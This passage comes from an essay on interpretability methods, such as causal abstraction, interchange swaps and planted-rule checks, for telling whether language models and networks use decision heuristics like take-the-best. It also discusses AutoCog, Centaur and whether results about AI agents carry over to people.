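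Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which we can think of as the coordinates of a point. Wu and colleagues used a method that learns a rotation of the coordinate axes, so that a few of the new coordinates carry a variable. This meant they didn't have to guess which neurons held the variable.

| Program | Variable swapped | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
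| Lower limit | whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Both limits | whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | the middle of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Whole range | both limits as a single unit | 72% | about 60% |

Alpaca itself was right 85% of the time, so the top two scores are about as high as one could expect. The two programs with those scores are compatible, because the second contains the variable of the first. The result is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the limits, but weaker evidence against the other two programs, because the search covered only the part of the prompt from the price onward. The range comes earlier, so the search could have missed a midpoint that Alpaca stored there.

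The mapping was also accurate in new conditions. The researchers fitted it on the range $5.49 to $8.49, and it scored 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51 without further fitting. They then applied the method to a network with random connections, which could not do the task. The best score on that network was 69%, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% in the new conditions. Wu and colleagues say that even a perfect score would identify a correct description, but perhaps not the only one.

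### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A network may also reach its answers in a way that no short program describes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to find the components that matter, which in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. They then examined individual neurons and found that about 200 (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right.

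Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. The model outputs 158 because many neurons each make that answer slightly more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, but a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped by just over 60% with the prompts that fit the pattern.

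They call this a "bag of heuristics", but the network applies all the partial rules at once and adds up their effects, whereas take-the-best stops at one cue.

A network that makes moral choices using partial rules could easily pass for one that uses a heuristic. In a hypothetical network, some neurons add strong support for any patient under 40, others count strongly against any patient over 65, and a third group adds weak support for light drinkers. The network always chooses a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old, the only ages in the survey. Neither group of age neurons responds to a 50-year-old or a 58-year-old, so the choice between them depends on drinking, as it would if the network ignored age gaps under 10 years. But the choice between a 41-year-old and a 64-year-old also depends on drinking, whereas that heuristic would base it on age. A researcher who suspects partial rules should therefore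 test many ages and look for clusters of exceptions.

Other researchers describe the arithmetic differently. Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models add numbers using features that repeat in cycles, as the last digit does. Nikankin and colleagues accept this as part of a more complex mechanism. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a later paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (2025), as evidence that networks do not store everything along straight directions.

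These accounts may be compatible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against looking for one true way to divide a network into parts, because biologists also explain the same organism in terms of organs, cells and molecules. By that reasoning, a network made of partial rules could still be using take-the-best, just as a calculator made of transistors can add. But the partial rules would together have to behave like take-the-best in new cases and under swaps. The network in the example above fails this requirement on the pair aged 41 and 64.

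### When several explanations pass

Two algorithms at the same level that both pass are a more serious problem than disagreement about levels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

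The researchers tested two such algorithms with swaps, and both got perfect scores in the same network. In total, they found 159 perfect ways to match one of the two algorithms to some of the neurons. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

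Many of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether a model weighs cues. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are a bigger problem. A researcher who tested only take-the-best on a kidney model could get a perfect score and never learn that a weighted sum would score just as well in the same network. Researchers can avoid this by testing specific rival algorithms, as Wu and colleagues did, and saying so when more than one passes.

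It is unclear whether the problem is worse in language models, because they are very large but also learn a great many tasks. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had many more valid explanations. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

An explanation may not have to be unique if it lets us predict and control a model, a view Méloux and colleagues take seriously. That standard suits an engineer who only wants a model to stop favoring the young. But a claim about the process a model uses has to get the steps right, and two algorithms with different steps cannot both be right at the same level of description.

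### Mappings that do the work themselves

Another problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be fairly simple, like the rotation Wu and colleagues used. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that each layer preserves all information about the input, that each layer can still produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

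In the kidney example, if the activations still contain all the details of the case, a flexible enough mapping can read off the cues, work out what take-the-best would choose after the swap, and write in activations that make the network give that answer. The score is then perfect even though the mapping, rather than the network, has carried out take-the-best.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". They used flexible mappings to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights. The algorithm also fitted small trained models that had not learned the task.

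Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest two defenses, one of which is to restrict the mapping. When they allowed only rotations and similar linear mappings, the scores followed the model's ability much more closely during training. But a linear mapping can miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, so a low score for take-the-best would not rule out that the network uses it. They say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings, and recommend deciding case by case.

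The other defense is to test the mapping on new material. The flexible mapping scored low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during fitting. For kidneys, the researcher could fit the mapping on some patients and test it on new ages, a different organ and other wordings. A mapping that merely memorized the right answers should fail these tests, so a high score would be much harder to explain away, like the score for Alpaca on a new price range.

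### Backup components and unnatural states

Removing a component can also mislead, because another component may compensate. The XOR network contained 85 parts that could each compute the function alone, so removing a neuron could leave some of them intact. In a deeper network, a later layer may also respond to the removal by supplying information that an earlier layer would normally have supplied.

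Comparing patients of the same age will usually reveal a backup, because the ablation then has no effect on those choices either. But suppose a model weighs both age and drinking, and its backup for drinking is active only when the ages differ. Ablating the main component for drinking then changes the choice between patients of the same age but not between patients of different ages. Take-the-best predicts the same pattern, even though this model weighs both features.

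The reverse error is also possible. In a model that does use take-the-best, the researcher may remove the component that stops drinking from affecting the choice when the ages differ. If a backup does the same job, drinking still has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that nothing was blocking it. Replacing the activations with those for "same age" is a better test than deleting them, because it leaves nothing missing for a backup to replace, although a second copy of the original age information can still interfere. Removing several components together also helps, if the researcher can find them all.

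Interventions can also put a network into a state it never enters on its own. Méloux and colleagues mention a debate over this. Critics of rotation-based methods warned that a swap can activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the model's normal behavior. Defenders replied, in part, that the method still predicts and controls what the model does. That answer is again more useful to engineers than to anyone making a process claim.

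Doubling the part of the activations that represents the difference in drinking can mislead as a test for take-the-best, because no real case produces a doubled signal for a yes-or-no cue. With weights of 4 for age, 2 for drinking and 1 for health, Patient A, the young heavy drinker, beats Patient B, the old light drinker in good health, by 4 points to 3. If the network weighs the cues, doubling the drinking signal should make Patient B win by 5 to 4. If it uses take-the-best, Patient A should still win, because the choice depends only on age. But a network that uses take-the-best might block drinking signals of the normal size and let a doubled one through, and it would then look like it was weighing the cues.

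Researchers can reduce this risk by copying only activations that occurred in real cases and by checking that the combined activations resemble those the network produces by itself. The check is needed because activations from different real cases can contradict each other. For example, if a network has age from one case and a "same age" flag from another that conflicts with it, what the network does next may be poor evidence of how it normally decides.

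### Planting the rule first

The best way to test a method is to try it on networks whose rule is known. In the kidney example, the method should distinguish a network that uses age-first take-the-best from one that uses a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1.

These two networks are surprisingly hard to produce. Training each one on its rule's choices will not work, because both would get identical training data and any difference between them would be accidental. Training on probabilities would give them different data, but then their outputs would reveal which network is which, and the internal method would not be needed to tell them apart. Even then, a network trained to produce the outputs of take-the-best could instead learn partial rules or steep weights that have the same effect.

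The researcher therefore has to build in the steps as well as the outputs. In very small networks, the researcher can set the connections by hand. Training a larger network to follow the steps can involve assigning some neurons to a variable, copying their activations between cases, and correcting the network whenever its answer differs from the program's. Wu and colleagues mention training methods of this kind. Both networks should also choose with the same 90% certainty in every pair, so that their outputs can't be used to tell them apart.

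The next step is to find a variable that only one of the rules has. Take-the-best can have a variable for which cue decides, and the weighted sum has no equivalent. A variable that both rules use, such as which patient is younger, can't distinguish them, because copying it from one pair to another only creates a different combination of cues, and the rules agree on every combination. The table shows how two swaps should affect the choice between Patient A and Patient B. Without any swap, both rules choose A.

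| What the researcher copies | From a pair of the same age who differ in drinking | From a pair in which the second patient is younger |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best: which cue decides | B | A |
| Weighted sum: points from age | B | B |

In the first column, the deciding cue changes from age to drinking, which favors B. The weighted sum also chooses B, because age now adds nothing and the other cues favor B by 3 points. In the second column, age is the deciding cue in both pairs, so copying "age decides" changes nothing and A still wins. Copying the points from age makes them favor B instead of A, so B wins by 7. The second swap therefore distinguishes a part of the network that holds the deciding cue from one that holds only the age comparison.

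The researcher now uses a linear mapping to search both networks for a part that behaves like the deciding cue under all such swaps, and tests the mapping on new cases. The method passes if it finds that part only in the take-the-best network. If it finds the part in both, the mapping is too flexible. Under the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, an unrestricted mapping could fit both rules to both networks perfectly. If it finds the part in neither, either the method is too weak or the planting failed. The researcher should also include an untrained network as a control and repeat the whole check with several training runs.

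In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks for which the best possible strategy is known. In one, a player choosing between two slot machines can play optimally by remembering only how often each has won and lost. The researchers learned mappings between the networks' memory and the memory of the ideal player. Trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal player, and the mapped memories led to similar outputs. But when the researchers compared the memories alone, a trained network often matched no better than an untrained one. They knew the best strategy but not whether the networks used it, so this was not a test with a planted rule.

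A method that passes the check may still fail on an ordinary language model. The researcher chooses which neurons hold a planted variable, while a rule that a model learned from text may be spread over many layers. But researchers can discard a method that fails on planted rules, and one that passes can tell these two rules apart in at least one setting.

### Compared with the uncertainty about people

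All of these objections apply to people too. A brain could reach age-first choices by adding up steep weights or combining partial rules, and psychologists have much less data for distinguishing these possibilities. Bröder and Newell could not tell whether people switch between separate rules or use one rule with a movable threshold. Nobody can copy the result of an age comparison from one magistrate's brain into another's, or test the same magistrate on thousands of swapped cases.

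It would therefore be unfair to demand a unique explanation for models' choices but not for people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either. If a model's choices fit a rule and internal swaps have the predicted effects in new cases, the model has passed a harder test than psychologists can give people using choices and response times.

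In other ways, the uncertainty is greater for models than for people. People have limited memory and can read only one thing at a time, which makes a rule that stops early plausible before any experiment. A language model with the whole case in its prompt doesn't have these limits, so the same choices are weaker evidence that it stops early. Models have also been trained on far more discussions of moral test cases than any participant has read. Finally, a flexible search through billions of activations can seem to find an algorithm that isn't there, which can't happen when a psychologist counts choices.

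Search tasks avoid much of the problem for both. If an agent never learns how much the patients drink, it cannot have weighed their actual drinking, whatever its network computes.

Less uncertainty should remain about a model than about people if researchers can read and change its activations, the question is limited to a few named rules, and the method has passed a check with planted rules. For a closed model, where researchers see only the answers, the uncertainty is about as large as for people, and probably larger, because the model's training text may contain the test. Swaps don't answer the harder question of whether a system responds to moral reasons at all. Wasson and colleagues point out that even perfectly ordered choices could come from a process without moral content. A network could have a variable that perfectly tracks which patient is younger and use it in the same way to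 choose between two used cars.

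## What a result about an AI agent says about people

Gigerenzer proposed his heuristics to explain how people behave. If an AI agent follows one, whether that is evidence about people depends on which of four claims a researcher wants to support. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What a result about an AI agent can show | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The heuristic can produce the behavior | An agent that runs the heuristic makes the same choices as people | The record of people's choices is accurate |
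| An environment favors the heuristic | Agents trained in that environment come to use it | People learned in a similar environment, under similar limits |
| A test method works | The method identifies rules that researchers planted | Human data suit the method as well as the agents' data do |
| People use the heuristic | Nothing by itself | People and the agent reach these choices in the same way |

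Supporting the weakest claim hardly requires AI. A program that always keeps the default would nearly reproduce the gap in donor registration between Germany and France, but so would a program that weighs the good of donating against a large penalty for switching. The networks that learned one-cue rules when complexity was penalized support the claim about environments, but they are evidence about people only because students did the same tasks. The extra premise needed for the strongest claim is almost the same as the claim, so the evidence has to come from people.

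### Automated discovery with human participants

AutoCog, the system Jagadish and colleagues built to test and revise theories, has run experiments on people as well as on simulated participants. In each cycle, two language-model agents each defend a theory and design an experiment whose results should favor it. Before collecting data, the system simulates both theories to check that 25 participants would be enough to distinguish the theories.

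To check the method, the researchers generated choices with one of three rules (take-the-best, tallying or a weighted sum) and started the search from the other two. They measured a theory's error as the mean squared difference, across pairs, between the predicted and actual share of choices for product B. After five cycles, the better of the two surviving theories had an error of 0.0025, compared with 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.0006 for a rerun of the true rule.

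The steps were harder to recover than the choices. A language model rated how closely the survivors' decision rules matched the true one, on a scale where 0.5 means partial overlap and 1 means the same rule. The average rating was 0.70, but fell to 0.53 when coin flips replaced three quarters of the choices.

The researchers then ran ten online experiments with 25 people each. Participants saw yes-or-no ratings from several experts, along with each expert's accuracy, and picked the better of two products. The search started from take-the-best and the weighted sum. The winning theory was a weighted sum in which each expert's weight is their accuracy raised to a power that differs from person to person. On an older study that the system had not used, this theory's error was 0.038, against 0.054 for the ordinary weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying.

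This theory can produce the same choices as either heuristic. A power of zero gives every expert the same weight, as in tallying. If the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a power of 5 gives weights of about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. Each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so the choices match take-the-best in every pair. The theory's success therefore doesn't show whether anyone stopped at the first useful expert. The error also uses the pooled choices of 25 people, so a group using different strategies could look like a group in which everyone weighs the experts, as in the kidney survey.

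In another run with 250 people, the ratings were whole numbers and the search started from take-the-best and tallying. Two theories tied with an error of 0.018, while the starting pair averaged 0.138. One is a weighted sum with diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 4 to 5. The other uses a threshold to treat each rating as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then weighs the results. The researchers preferred diminishing returns because it predicted a nearly even split in only 20% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the threshold theory.

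The researchers registered the predictions of the diminishing-returns theory in advance and tested them on new participants. Fifty people chose between pairs designed so that the theory and an older rule predicted different choices. They made the choice the theory predicted more often than the one the older rule predicted, by 26 percentage points for the weighted sum, 36 for tallying and 27 for take-the-best. Another 100 people chose between a one-point lead at the low end of the scale and an equal lead at the high end, and preferred the low-end lead 58% of the time.

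This is good evidence against the three older rules as descriptions of how people typically choose in this task. But the follow-up did not include the threshold theory, which can also explain the preference for low-end leads. Someone who is satisfied with any rating of at least 1 would care about the difference between 0 and 1 but not the difference between 4 and 5. It is therefore still unclear whether people weigh the size of a rating or only check that it is good enough.

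### Centaur and the shortcut objection

Recruiting people limits how many experiments such a system can run, so researchers have looked for a model that could answer in place of human participants. The best-known candidate is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, all transcribed into text.

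Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choices of participants left out of its training, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialized models. Both figures are calculated from the published errors. Centaur also did well on several kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including the Moral Machine dilemmas.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between products. They started with a rule generated by another language model, in which people tally the ratings and use take-the-best to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more accurate expert favored it. They then replaced the tie-breaking rule with an average of the two heuristics, and the revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did. They concluded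 that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted sum.

The conclusion that people used two heuristics is doubtful because the researchers' equations express both as weighted sums. Take-the-best has weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and tallying has four equal weights. Averaging them gives another weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56 if both heuristics count equally. Centaur helped the researchers find better weights, but the choices do not show that anyone used two heuristics.

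Critics have questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it beat the specialized models even without a description of the task, by using patterns in each participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it predicted people best. With only the past choices in the prompt, it still beat the specialized models on two of the four. It beat them on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J".

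The last two results are weaker evidence of a shortcut. Without the instructions, the prompt still described what the participant saw and how many points each choice earned. Centaur was also trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions, and a transcript in which the participant keeps pressing other keys is a good reason to doubt that they will always press J. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur did best with the full text in all four tasks.

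A model can predict people well and still be a poor substitute for them. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it is given that person's real earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had it continue from its own choices instead, and it sometimes failed to adapt after the rewards were reversed.

The Centaur team did not respond when Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. But several members have since conceded, in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026), that such models may rely on shortcuts. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses on people. They also have new evidence in Centaur's favor. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and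 colleagues (2026) report that Centaur's extra training improved its predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

The broadest test of the shortcut objection so far used smaller models trained on the same data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) removed parts of the prompt and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, averaged over 27 experiments. The models kept 84% of that advantage without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with placeholders such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So past choices alone do not explain these models' success, although the unfamiliar wording may have caused some of the drop. Oh and Gobet still say that the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

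Removing information from such a model can also mislead. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026), simulated participants chose among four options based on past rewards. A version of Llama trained on their choices predicted those choices better than a simple learning model did. Xie then replaced each participant's rewards with someone else's. The prediction error of the true rule, which had generated the choices, rose by 2.07. Llama's rose by only 0.19, presumably because it could rely on the past choices. The simple model responded more like the true rule than Llama did, but in a second task Llama both predicted choices better and responded more like the true rule.

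In the kidney case, deleting the line about drinking from a Centaur-like model's prompt could therefore have little effect, even if drinking mattered a great deal to the people whose choices the model was trained on. The risk may be smaller when each case is independent of the last, but Xie did not test such cases.

### Theories found without people

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, tested whether theories found with Centaur also apply to people. They started AutoCog from take-the-best and tallying and ran it for 25 cycles with Centaur as the only source of choices. They then compared the final theories with the ten human experiments that used whole-number ratings.

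| Theory | Source | Error on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | starting theory | 0.110 |
| Tallying | starting theory | 0.161 |
| Stop at a cue with a large enough difference, otherwise weigh all cues | Centaur's choices | 0.021 |
| Weigh each difference relative to the largest one | Centaur's choices | 0.034 |
| Diminishing returns | human choices | 0.018 |
| Satisfactory or unsatisfactory | human choices | 0.018 |

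The best theory from Centaur did almost as well as the two human-derived theories, which had the advantage of coming from these same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful here despite being wrong about many things, because it only has to favor the right theory when two theories disagree. They recommend switching to people when the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ too much from the simulator's training data.

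The result depends more on human data than it appears to, because Centaur's training included human choices in the yes-or-no version of this task. Take-the-best and tallying were also easy to beat because they ignore the size of differences in ratings. The main difficulty in inferring how people decide is that the errors of the two remaining theories are too close to tell which one describes people. The best theory from Centaur can stop at one cue, while the diminishing-returns theory always uses them all.

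### Reasons for and against transfer

The most direct objection to generalizing from AI agents to people is that their limits differ. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the AI model Centaur lacks even the most basic constraints on human thinking. Their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A model may therefore lack some of the limits that lead people to stop at one cue.

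People and language models also have different stakes. A magistrate who follows the prosecution's request can share the blame with the prosecution if a released defendant commits another crime, and someone who defies an authority may be punished. A language model has no career or body to protect, so it may lack part of what makes these heuristics attractive to people.

Models learn from text that contains human verdicts, so a model that agrees with people adds little independent evidence about them. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, as in the kidney study, where some models put age first and people did not. Binz and colleagues found that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people, and that this gap has grown in newer models. They suggest that training for correct reasoning may overwrite human heuristics the original model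 had learned. The assistants that researchers usually study may therefore be the wrong models to test for these heuristics.

Some results depend only on the task. Whether two rules disagree about a pair of patients depends on arithmetic, and whether tit-for-tat is a good strategy depends on how often partners meet. People and networks also both learn from their surroundings, so both may learn to use a single cue when the environment makes it sufficient. Models can also suggest precise hypotheses that psychologists had not considered, as AutoCog did with diminishing returns. These are good reasons to test a model's ideas on people, but they don't establish that people and the model share a process.

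### Testing the same pair on a model and on people

A two-way design could begin with the version of the kidney search task that states the maximum number of drinks a day. Suppose two patients differ in age by 15 years. A weigher who counts a daily drink as three years of age can decide without looking up the patients' drinking if the maximum is four drinks, but not if it is eight. A strict take-the-best user who ranks age first doesn't look it up in either case.

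The researcher would first run simulated agents with planted rules to check that the analysis can tell these two apart. Language-model agents could then help find wordings and age gaps that give stable results whichever patient comes first. The researcher would then write down the predictions before giving people the same task on a Mouselab screen.

People weigh drinking differently, so the age gap has to suit each participant. Someone who counts a drink as only one year would skip the drinking information in both versions of the 15-year case and look like a take-the-best user. A gap of six years would work for this person, since drinking could count for at most four years in one version and eight in the other. The researcher could estimate beforehand how many years each person counts per drink, using a set of cases with every fact visible.

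If people don't look up drinking in either version but the agent does when the maximum is eight, the researcher can give the agent a human limit, such as a charge for each request or a prompt that keeps only the last two facts. If the agent then stops looking up drinking too, that limit might explain what people do. That explanation predicts that people will look up drinking more often when requests are free or when the facts they have opened stay on the screen. If only the agent skips looking up drinking, it may be using the heuristic, but the result doesn't support the claim that people do.

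The model stage saves more when participants are hard to recruit. AutoCog's participants received $0.80 each, so a run with 250 people cost about $200, and there is little reason to replace them. Magistrates and transplant doctors are much harder to recruit, and a researcher who can get only 20 of them for an hour should not use that hour on pairs that don't distinguish between the rules.
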